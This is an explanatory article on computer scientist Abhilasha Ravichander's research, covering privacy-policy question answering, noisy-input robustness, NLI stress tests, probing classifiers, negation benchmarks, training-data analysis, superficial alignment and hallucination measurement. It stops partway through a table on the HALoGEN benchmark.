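# Abhilasha Ravichander: career and research

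## Education and work on privacy questions, to 2022

Abhilasha Ravichander is a computer scientist in natural language processing (NLP), the study and development of computer systems that handle human language. Most of her work concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text from a large body of writing (their training data) and can then answer questions or write. On her homepage, Ravichander says she aims to explain how training data shapes a model's behaviour, understand why reasoning and factual accuracy fail, and give people more control over the development of AI.

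Ravichander completed her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2022 and then held two postdoctoral posts in Seattle, at the Allen Institute for AI (2023–2024) and the University of Washington (2024–2025). She joined the tenure-track faculty of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany in November 2025, after the institute announced her appointment in September (MPI-SWS, 2025).

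### Degrees and advisors

Ravichander studied computer science and engineering at P.E.S. Institute of Technology from 2011 to 2015. Her first research, during a summer visit to the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai in 2014, was on algorithms for hard graph problems. She then held two software jobs in Bangalore. As an intern at Amazon in 2015, she worked on calculating delivery charges, and at Sensara Technologies, until June 2016, she designed an algorithm that finds the exact video frame at which an advertisement begins. She then moved to Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute for a master's degree (2016–2018) and stayed for her doctorate (2018–2022).

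Ravichander had two doctoral advisors, Eduard Hovy and Norman Sadeh, and no paper listed in her 2024 CV has both as co-authors. With Hovy she wrote about how models handle numbers and word meanings, including her papers that probe a model's internal workings, and about question answering over noisy input. With Sadeh she wrote mainly about privacy, though he also co-authored an early paper on stress tests for language understanding. Her two research internships, at Microsoft Research in 2019 and the Allen Institute for AI in 2021, were in language understanding.

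### PrivacyQA

Privacy law in the United States, the European Union and many other places relies on a principle called notice and choice, under which companies publish policies on what they do with personal data, and people are meant to read them and decide whether to use the product. In practice, hardly anyone reads the policies. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) proposed instead letting people ask about the one thing that worries them and having a program find the relevant sentences. To measure how well programs could do this, they built PrivacyQA, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items for comparing systems.

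They began with 35 apps from the Google Play Store, some with more than five million installs and some with fewer, because small developers may write cruder policies. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each app's name, description and screenshots. The researchers withheld the privacy policy so that people would not simply ask about practices it described. The workers were asked to imagine a trusted privacy assistant and write five questions for it, and were paid $2 for about eight minutes' work.

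This produced 1,750 questions averaging about eight words, such as "will my data be sold to advertisers?" About two-thirds concerned what the company collects or shares with others. Seven people with legal training then read the policies, which average more than 3,000 words, and marked the sentences relevant to each question. The 400 questions about eight of the apps became the test set, and at least three experts answered each of them.

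The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 as a percentage. It combines precision (P), the share of the selected sentences that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct sentences that the system finds, as 2PR/(P + R). For example, if an expert marks four sentences and a system picks five, including two of those four, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44.

The scoring procedure handles disagreement by leaving out one expert at a time, taking the system's best match with the remaining experts, and averaging the results. For example, when a crowdworker asked "who is allowed to use the app", most of the experts declined to answer, while the rest marked a sentence that bars children under 13. If there were three experts and two declined, a system that returned nothing would match at least one remaining expert in every round and score 1. A system that returned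 the sentence about children would score 0 in the round that omits the expert who chose it and 1 in the other two, for an average of 0.67. The partial answer therefore scores lower than no answer, and this way of scoring may suit lawyers better than parents.

The best system of 2019 scored 39.8. It used BERT, a language model from Google, in two stages: one copy judged from the question alone whether a policy was likely to answer it, and another then judged each sentence of the policy. BERT without the first stage scored 39.0. Simple word matching scored below 20, while a program that declared every question unanswerable would score 28.0. The experts, scored against one another, reached 68.9, about 29 points above the best system. The gap was also wide on questions about sharing with third parties, about a quarter of the total, where BERT scored 26 and the experts 61.

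The human figure measures agreement among lawyers and does not guarantee that their answers are correct. The lawyers disagreed on 26 of 100 sampled test questions, most often because they interpreted the question's intent differently.

### Questions a policy cannot answer

The more lasting part of the work may be its analysis of 573 questions that the policy did not answer. Earlier researchers had treated all such questions alike. Ravichander and colleagues asked their legal experts to explain why each one had no answer.

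About 4% of the 573 unanswered questions made no sense. Of the remainder, 17% had nothing to do with privacy ("will the app consume much space?") and 33% concerned privacy but lay outside what a policy covers, such as whether the messaging app Viber had suffered breaches. The other half were questions that a policy might well address, though a third of these were too vague or ambiguous to answer. Almost 96% of the clear ones were questions that a privacy policy could reasonably be expected to answer, but the app's policy did not. By these percentages, roughly 180 of the 573 questions, nearly a third, went unanswered because of gaps in the policy. If an assistant replied "no answer found" to all 573, users could not tell when such a gap was the reason.

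### The case for shorter answers

The relevant passages in PrivacyQA average 139.6 words, which is long for an answer to an eight-word question. In *PolicyQA*, Ahmad, Chi and colleagues (2020) argued that a system should instead highlight a short span of text, so that the reader can find the fact at once. Their answers average 13.5 words. They built the dataset from OPP-115, a collection of 115 website policies in which annotators had already marked spans by topic. Two annotators wrote 714 questions to fit those spans, which yielded 25,017 combinations of question, passage and answer.

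BERT scored up to 56.6 F1 on PolicyQA. This score is not comparable to the 39.8 on PrivacyQA, because a PolicyQA system receives a passage of about 100 words that always contains the answer, whereas a PrivacyQA system must search a whole policy that may not contain one. PolicyQA's annotators also saw the answers when they wrote their questions, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this made the questions more generic.

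Short answers can mislead, as one of PolicyQA's examples shows. For the question "Is my information shared with others?", the answer marked in Amazon's policy is "we do not give that business your name and address". In the policy, those words apply only to promotional offers that Amazon sends on behalf of other companies. A user who saw only this answer could take it for a general promise. The argument for short answers is good when the fact is simple, such as a type of data collected, but weaker when the answer depends on conditions.

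### From a benchmark to a programme

In *Breaking Down Walls of Text* (2021), Ravichander, Black and colleagues surveyed what NLP could do for privacy more widely. They called notice and choice "fundamentally broken" and cited an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website one visits would take about 250 hours a year. They wrote that newer law had not fixed this, since policies had grown longer under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

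The survey covers tools for regulators and companies as well as consumers. In one project that Ravichander worked on, researchers compared the policies of more than a million Android apps with the apps' code, found many potential breaches of the rules, and passed some of the results to the US Federal Trade Commission. For consumers, Ravichander and colleagues favoured question answering over general summaries because people care about different things. They acknowledged that a person must know enough to ask the right question, so they suggested assistants that raise issues unprompted and report how far a policy answers a question instead of choosing between yes and no. What a policy omits can matter in law, as when the Federal Trade Commission took action against the app Path, whose policy listed some kinds of data it collected but not users' contacts.

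The survey warns that a company building an assistant to explain its own privacy policy has an interest in the answers. It also warns that better reading tools will not by themselves fix the system, which also needs clearer disclosures and regulators who enforce them.

The survey called for studies with visually impaired users, and Ravichander joined one the same year. For *Understanding How to Inform Blind and Low-Vision Users about Data Privacy* (2024), Feng, Ravichander and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States by Zoom or telephone in 2021, for about an hour each. The interviewers asked people to imagine, without seeing a prototype, a digital assistant that could answer any privacy question, and to describe what they would want from it.

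Fifteen of the 21 wanted to use both speech and text. Three strongly preferred to type because dictation on their devices made too many mistakes, and another three preferred a human expert after bad experiences with chatbots. Sixteen would trust a non-profit organisation to build the assistant, and 12 said they would distrust a company whose own data practices were in question, which supports the concern about incentives raised in the survey. Eight were concerned about what the assistant would do with their data.

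Unexpectedly, 17 participants had read at least a few privacy policies, and 10 of the 13 who had looked for privacy information had found it. The sample may partly explain these results, since every participant had some college education and most were recruited through the National Federation of the Blind. The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, so most participants could only picture the assistant they were judging as a better Siri or Alexa.

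### NoiseQA

Ravichander, Hovy and others had already measured the problem raised by the complaint about dictation. Benchmarks normally give a system clean, correctly spelled questions. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia et al., 2021) tested what happens when the question first passes through a speech recogniser, a keyboard or a translation program.

They took 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages from a standard reading test and altered only the questions. For speech, three people read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed them. For typing, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed, so they could not correct mistakes. For translation, Google's translator turned professional translations in ten languages back into English. The errors are often small but change what the question asks. For example, "What has a Lama determined to do?" became a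 question about a llama. Four systems of the time had the following F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Clean question | Spoken | Typed | Translated from German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 57.6 | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 67.1 | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 73.6 | 83.4 | 82.1 |

Speech lowered scores the most. BERT lost more than 17 points, while RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, lost about 11. The two had scored level on clean questions, so a developer comparing only those scores would have had no reason to prefer RoBERTa. The effect of translation depended on the language. BERT's score fell by 6% on questions translated from German but by 16%, to 71.0, on questions translated from Thai.

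Part of the loss came simply from punctuation, which speech recognisers usually leave out. Removing it from the clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points, and adding a question mark to the end of each transcribed question raised its score on those by 6.5. Retraining BERT on questions with artificial errors helped more, raising its score on speech from 67.1 to 75.9, though its score on clean questions fell slightly. The same retraining raised its scores on typing and translation by less than a point each.

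The researchers also generated errors by machine for all three routes, but these were a poor guide to the size of the problem. Transcripts of a synthetic voice had 17% of words wrong, compared with 31% for human speech, while the simulated typing errors were far more severe than real ones. The human sample was small, enough to establish that speech errors are a serious problem but not to measure their size for any particular group of speakers.

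Ravichander presented this line of work as a way to serve people whom ordinary tests overlook. In a research abstract in *Abhilasha Ravichander*, a UT Austin profile from her time as a doctoral student, she wrote that many people with visual and motor impairments prefer to have the option of using voice. The 2021 interviews support her emphasis on voice as an option.

### Privacy questions in 2025 and 2026

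The scores from 2019 to 2021 describe models that are long out of date, but the first comparisons with newer models showed little improvement. In *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored about the same as BERT on PolicyQA. It also hallucinated, making statements that contradicted the text it had been given. The scores were based on the number of words shared with a reference answer, a measure that gives little credit for a correct answer in different words. The same researchers got a clearer result from a study with 100 participants. Those who used an assistant built on the model scored 2.6 out of 3 on comprehension and took 5.5 minutes, while those who read the policy themselves scored 1.8 and took 15.8 minutes.

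By 2026, models and human readers often gave the same answers about privacy policies. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) reports that people and a model agreed more than 80% of the time on three of four set questions about online shops' policies. Four of the disagreements were human mistakes, and misplaced statements in badly written policies were among the causes. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), researchers ran newer models on the policies of ten very popular apps and checked whether the output matched the policy text. Between 92% and 98% of it did, depending on the model and the prompt. The mismatches that the researchers examined by hand came from truncated sentences, not invented text. They caution that findings from ten policies may not hold for others.

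*LegalBench-RAG* (2024) combines PrivacyQA with three other legal datasets to measure how well a system retrieves the right passages. It ranks PrivacyQA the easiest of the four, probably because laypeople wrote the questions. In November 2026 the system in *AI-Voyager* (2026) achieved an average recall of 99.1% on a smaller version of that benchmark when it retrieved 15 passages per question. Finding the relevant text is therefore close to solved on this test. But each of the 194 PrivacyQA questions in it has at least one relevant passage, so the benchmark omits cases where the policy doesn't address the question and a good assistant would have to tell the user so.

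## Testing what language models encode and understand, 2018–2022

While she worked on privacy, Ravichander studied whether models that score well on language benchmarks have the abilities those scores suggest. In some papers, she and her co-authors altered the test items and checked whether the models still scored well. In others, they examined what information a model stores internally and whether the model uses it.

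### Stress tests for inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of reading two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and deciding whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "I hate the Cinderella story" contradicts "I love the Cinderella story". Researchers treated NLI as a general test of understanding because it draws on word meaning, grammar, numbers and knowledge of the world. For MultiNLI, a large dataset of the time, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three relationships.

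In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) asked whether good scores on MultiNLI reflected understanding or pattern matching. Aakanksha Naik and Ravichander contributed equally to the paper, which won a prize at the COLING conference. The team began with 100 premise-hypothesis pairs that a leading model had labelled wrongly. Word overlap caused 29 of the errors, because the model tended to label a hypothesis as following from the premise if the two shared many words. Negation caused another 13.

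They then wrote programs that generated thousands of new pairs, with a separate test for each weakness. For antonyms, the program replaced a word in a sentence with its opposite and paired the result with the original. For numbers, it took sentences from algebra problems and changed a quantity or added "more than" or "less than". Three further tests relied on the logical rule that joining a statement that is always true to a sentence doesn't change what follows from it. The word overlap test added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation test added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test added "and true is true" five times to the premise. The last test introduced spelling mistakes.

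The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the leading model and for a simple BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Test | Leading model | Simple BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| Antonyms | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Numbers | 21.2 | 31.3 |
| Word overlap | 47.2 | 57.0 |
| Negation | 39.5 | 51.4 |
| Length | 48.2 | 49.7 |
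| Spelling | 51.1 | 65.0 |

The two sentences in each antonym pair were almost identical, so the models usually answered that one followed from the other and scored worse than chance. At least two of three human annotators agreed with the intended label on 86% of a sample of these pairs, so faulty test items can't explain scores this low. The simple model beat the leading one on five of the six tests, although it had scored lower on the original data.

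The negation result is harder to interpret. If the word "not" had misled the models, they should have answered "contradiction" too often, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The models answered "neutral" more often, probably because the added words made the two sentences less alike, so the test is a poor measure of how well models understand negation.

Retraining did not solve the problem, because the simple BiLSTM learned to ignore only one particular phrase. After it trained on examples containing "and false is not true", its score on that test rose to 68.9%, but it scored 49.0% when the researchers changed the added phrase to "green is not red".

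The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits the paper with introducing the term "stress-test" and lists later stress tests for definitions, word meaning and other skills. It also describes how researchers can interpret a failure by training the model on part of the stress test and checking whether its performance recovers. This helps to distinguish a gap in the training data from a limit of the model.

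### Hypernymy in BERT

Ravichander spent the summer of 2019 as an intern at Microsoft Research in Montreal, where she studied what BERT encodes about hypernyms, which are words for broader categories, as "bird" is for "robin". BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so researchers can test it by giving it "A robin is a ___" and seeing which word it rates most probable. Allyson Ettinger had run this test with 18 nouns and found that BERT did very well.

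In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) reasoned that a system with general knowledge of categories should be able to complete the plural "Robins are ___" as well as the singular form. They extended the test to 576 prompts and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to nine categories, such as bird, vehicle and tree. BERT ranked the right category first for 67.5% of the singular sentences, 44.1% of the plural ones, and both forms in 36.6% of cases. It completed "cars are" with "trees". Testing only singular sentences would have overstated the knowledge BERT could apply consistently by almost a factor of two. Word2vec, an older method that represents each word with one fixed list of numbers, got both forms right in 43.8% of cases.

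BERT did better, at 78.3%, on pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact form "[noun] is a [category]". Ravichander and colleagues took this as a sign that the model may have been recalling phrases from its training data. But BERT also did better on more frequent nouns, so frequency could explain part of the difference.

BERT may fail the plural test even when it has stored the fact, because "Robins are" often leads to an adjective in ordinary English. The researchers acknowledged that a template may not suit the knowledge it targets. Hanna and Mareček, in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, later reported accuracy of up to 57% and found that BERT with prompts outperformed other unsupervised methods. Their finding is compatible with the earlier one, because a model can be a useful source of facts while applying them unreliably. Ravichander and colleagues likewise distinguished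 using a model to extract facts from crediting it with a general ability.

They also trained a small classifier on BERT's representations, the lists of numbers it uses to encode words, to judge whether one word was a hypernym of (a broader term for) another. The classifier scored 92.8% on new words from the training categories but 58.5% on new categories, where guessing would score 50%. The choice of test items could therefore determine whether BERT appeared to understand the relation.

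### Probing the Probing Paradigm

A small model of this kind is called a probing classifier, or probe. To look for verb tense, for example, researchers train a main model on a task such as NLI and then freeze it. They run new sentences through it, record its representation of each, and train the probe to predict the tense from those numbers alone. If the probe succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the representations must contain information related to tense. Many researchers went further and concluded that the main model relied on tense to do its task.

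In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested that conclusion by creating a case in which it should be false. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense cannot help a model label these pairs, because it is the same in all of them. They trained NLI models on this control dataset and probed them for tense. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equally large sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

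The table shows the probe's accuracy for a BiLSTM that represents a sentence by averaging its internal states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained where the property was useless | Trained on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Number of the subject | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Number of the object | 75.5 | 76.1 |

The probe predicted each property almost equally well in both cases. On past-tense test pairs, the model trained on the control dataset was also slightly more accurate at NLI (65.1% against 63.5%), which supports the assumption that it did not need tense there. The researchers sorted the sentences automatically, and their tense labels matched the standard probing benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the control dataset. However, a small number of them is unlikely to explain scores this close.

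Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing individual words, learned beforehand from a large body of text. The embedding for a verb such as "walked" can therefore encode tense before NLI training begins. When the researchers started from random numbers instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, so the higher figure reflected both the embeddings' training and NLI training. Even with random starting numbers, the model trained on the control dataset and its size-matched counterpart gave similar results (63.1% and 63.8%).

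The last experiment used an artificial task so that the researchers could control all of the model's input. The "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random position in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so it carried no information about the answer. In one version, the model solved the task perfectly, yet a classifier could still tell from its representations about 90% of the time whether a string contained a c. Smaller networks retained less information about the c, which suggests that models keep irrelevant details when they have enough capacity.

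These experiments show that a probe can detect a property that the model does not use, so a high probe score cannot establish which information the model relies on. Ravichander and colleagues added that the probe may instead be detecting something correlated with the property.

They left tests of transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's leading language models, to later work. Their central point does not depend on those tests, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that the usual inference is unsafe. But the experiments cannot show how often the inference fails in transformers.

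They also tried to test whether a model needed a property by removing it through adversarial training, in which the main model learns to prevent a classifier from detecting the property. This did not fully remove it. When the letter c was random noise, a new classifier could recover it at least 94% of the time at every strength of suppression they tried, even though the classifier used in training did no better than chance. A model may therefore still contain information that the classifier used in training can't detect.

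The paper still supports using probes when people apply a model's representations to another task, because a probe can show what information is available in them, however it came to be encoded.

### Testing use by removing information

Adversarial training changes the model under study. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which cites the work of Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, proposed a method that edits the model's representations and leaves the model itself unchanged. The researchers train a simple probe for a property, find the directions in the representation that the probe uses, and remove those directions by projection. They repeat this with new probes until none does better than always choosing the most common answer. Then they test whether the model does worse at its own task.

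They applied the method to BERT, which normally predicted the word at a given position with 94% accuracy when it had the whole sentence as input. When they removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, accuracy fell to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. A probe could also detect with 85% accuracy where phrases began, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. BERT therefore appears to use parts of speech at this stage but not phrase boundaries, although probes can detect both. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to the task.

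The method works less well for properties spread across many directions. To erase grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove so many directions that removing the same number at random cut accuracy to 12%. Removing the targeted directions cut it to 7%, which leaves little room to measure the effect of grammar itself.

Other researchers were more concerned that a powerful probe might learn a property by itself and so reveal little about the model. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that using only simple probes did not solve this problem, because such probes made representations that recorded only which word was present seem to contain more grammar than BERT's. They proposed reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together. This shows how easily a probe can read a property, but it does not show whether the model uses that property.

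Yonatan Belinkov, Ravichander's co-author, reviewed the debate in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). He recommended control datasets for properties of whole sentences. For properties of single words, he recommended a test by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in which the probe must also learn random labels, so that researchers can subtract what it achieves by memorising. He advised researchers to intervene in a model to find out what information it uses. The evidence he reviewed on whether models use the information that probes find was mixed. In one study, researchers improved a language model's handling of subject-verb agreement by using a probe to adjust its internal states, so probes sometimes find information that a model uses.

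### How researchers judge probes in 2025 and 2026

The distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses has become standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Before the Choice* (2026) still cites the paper by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy for the finding that a probe can score highly on a property the model does not need.

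Newer experiments show the same gap in transformers between what a probe can detect and what affects the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024. They split that activity into thousands of features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's true-or-false answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. On data not used for the ranking, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. In this one model, the probe was a partial guide to what affected the answer.

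A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, yet changing those parts altered the model's answer. In the final layer, the probe read the count accurately, but changing the same parts had little effect. The middle-layer result complicates a suggestion in the 2020 paper that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

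Researchers continue to use probes because they are simple and often work well. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders, the more elaborate tool that Tiwari and colleagues used to split activity into features, do not consistently beat simple methods at reading properties. Researchers also steer a model's behaviour using the directions that probes find. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe worked well throughout the first 16 layers of one model. This narrowed the search, but it took intervention to show that changes at one of those layers had by far the most effect.

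### CondaQA

Ravichander returned to studying negation in the summer of 2021 as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI, advised by Matt Gardner and Ana Marasović. The project became CondaQA, an English reading test. The 2018 stress test had added an irrelevant "not" to each sentence, whereas the questions in *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) are about what follows from a negated statement in a real passage.

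CondaQA, a benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, uses Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. It covers more than 200 ways of expressing one, including "nobody", "in the absence of" and prefixes such as the "il" in "illegal". Crowdworkers rewrote each passage three times, once to change the wording but keep the meaning, once to change what the negation applied to, and once to remove the negation. For example, one passage described a ban on both selling alcohol and transporting it outside the home, and a rewritten version banned only sales.

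The crowdworkers also wrote questions about the consequences of the original statement and answered them for all four versions. In one passage, unprocessed palm oil is deep red because it is rich in carotene, and the question is whether a shopper who wants carotene should judge the oil by its colour. The full set has 14,182 questions with answers, and five more people checked each one in the development and test portions.

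Besides accuracy, the researchers measured consistency, the share of questions a system answers correctly for all four versions of the passage. The table shows both as percentages.

| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer ("No") | 47.8 | 1.4 |
| BERT (large version), trained on CondaQA | 46.3 | 2.2 |
| InstructGPT, given a few examples and asked to reason in steps | 66.3 | 27.3 |
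| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CondaQA | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| People | 91.9 | 81.6 |

Part of the gap in consistency follows from the gap in accuracy. A system that was right 73% of the time, with unrelated errors, would answer all four versions correctly only about 29% of the time. The passages in which the negation applied to something new gave more direct evidence of a problem. When UnifiedQA had answered the original question correctly and the change left the answer the same, it was right again 91% of the time. When the change altered the answer, it was right only 63% of the time and often kept its old answer.

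The researchers also checked whether a system could succeed without reading the passage. A model that saw only the question scored 52.3%, and one that also saw the negating word or phrase scored 56.8%. The second model scored higher than BERT, but its consistency was only 14.9%. Accuracy alone could therefore make a system look better at negation than it was, and Ravichander and colleagues recommended that other benchmarks report consistency too.

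These scores are for models from 2022, but the benchmark remained in use. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) uses CondaQA as the main test of a new training method.

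## Postdoctoral work in Seattle, 2023–2025

Ravichander joined the Allen Institute for AI in 2023 as a Young Investigator, the institute's title for its postdoctoral researchers, and moved to the University of Washington in 2024. Her CV lists Yejin Choi as her advisor at the university. Choi had already co-authored several of her papers from the institute. Her other regular co-authors in Seattle included Bill Yuchen Lin, Nouha Dziri, Khyathi Chandu and Faeze Brahman. In 2025 she presented her research at universities in the United States and Germany and appeared on the Women in AI Research podcast.

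In 2020, Ravichander suspected that BERT was repeating phrases from its training data, but she could check only one sentence pattern on Wikipedia. In Seattle, she worked with people who were building tools to search training data directly.

### Searching the training data

By 2023, developers were training language models on text from much of the public web. They usually described how they had collected it but not what it contained. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built one tool that counts features across a whole collection and another that finds every document containing a given phrase. They applied the tools to ten collections used to train well-known models. Ravichander was the fourth of the paper's 13 authors.

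About half the documents in RedPajama, a collection built to reproduce the training data of Meta's Llama model, were duplicates. The largest collection, mC4-en, contained an estimated 200 million email addresses. The researchers also looked for contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's test items appear in the training data, so that a model can score well by recalling them. They searched four collections for 82 benchmarks and didn't find 67 of them. But RedPajama contained more than half the test items of eight benchmarks, including every item of COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. These figures are upper limits, because they searched for the text of each test item but not its answer.

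The work also helped the institute build its own collection, Dolma. Elazar and colleagues say that their analyses exposed faults in it during development, including bugs in the removal of duplicates. *Dolma* (2024) describes the collection, which contains three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from websites, scientific papers, computer code, books, social media and encyclopedias. The institute released it as part of its OLMo project, which also published a language model with its training data. Luca Soldaini led Dolma and Dirk Groeneveld led OLMo, and Ravichander was among the many authors on both. At the ACL conference in 2024, Dolma won the Best Resource Paper award and OLMo won the Best Theme Paper award.

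### What alignment training changes

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text and may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant with alignment training, in which it learns from example answers and often from human judgements of which answers are better. In 2023, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reported good results with only 1,000 examples and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it a style of response.

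*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) tested this by comparing models before and after alignment. Bill Yuchen Lin led the paper, and Ravichander was the second of eight authors. They recorded the answers of the aligned model Llama-2-7b-chat to 1,000 instructions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base version of the model the instruction and the answer so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to the aligned model's next token.

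The aligned model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The largest differences were mainly in tokens that concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the answer went on. Tokens that carried the facts usually matched. However, the base model was always continuing text that the aligned model had written. It might never have begun the answer in the same way, so close agreement at later positions doesn't show that it could have produced the answer alone.

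The researchers therefore tried to get good answers from base models without further training. They wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, that contained general instructions and three sample questions with polite, well-organised answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, while the version aligned by its developer averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after alignment training. The smaller Llama-2-7b scored 2.90 with a plain prompt and 4.33 with URIAL, but its aligned version scored 4.47, mostly because it was safer. Lin and colleagues cautioned that models might still need further training for coding, mathematics and use as interactive agents.

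The result was weaker on other models and tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations scored out of 10, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after its developer's alignment training. Most of that gap came from the follow-up questions, which URIAL's examples did not cover. Part of URIAL's success came from the settings that control how a model picks each token. With those settings and no examples, one base model scored 6.61 on the opening questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

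Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that improvements in format levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. They also showed that a model used as a grader can reward style over substance. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time. URIAL's scores also came from GPT models, so they should be treated with caution, although people agreed with 87.8% of the GPT-based comparisons that Lin and colleagues asked them to check.

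Researchers have since asked the same question about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to improve reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team reports in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) that this training left a model's predictions almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions. But the few changes matter a great deal. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a base model write solutions to 120 competition maths problems, but replaced about 4% of the tokens with the trained model's choices. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. A count of changed tokens, such as the one in "The Unlocking Spell", is therefore a poor measure of how much training has improved a model.

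The other part of the hypothesis, that the ability comes from pretraining, has more support. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a base model got wrong and its trained version got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists partly because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They measure the length of the shortest program that can bring a base model to a chosen score. A program of about 545 bytes brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school maths problems. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the score stopped rising only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. By this measure, a very small program can draw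 out much of what a base model learned in pretraining, but reaching the model's best performance may require a far larger one.

### HALoGEN

Language models hallucinate when they contradict established facts or the text they were given. Measuring how often this happens is slow because someone has to check every claim in a long answer. In *HALoGEN* (2025), Ravichander and her colleagues automated the checking and then looked for the source of the errors in training data. Ravichander and Shrusti Ghela were joint first authors, and David Wadden and Yejin Choi were co-authors. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2025.

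The benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine domains, and the model should answer in six of them. The table shows how the researchers found errors in those six and the share of GPT-4's factual claims that were wrong.

| Domain | Example of a task | What counts as a hallucination | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Write a Python program that solves a stated problem | A package missing from the Python Package Index | 4 |
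| Summaries | Summarise a news article | A claim the article does not support | 3 |
| Simplification | Make a passage easier to read | A claim the passage does not support | 5 |
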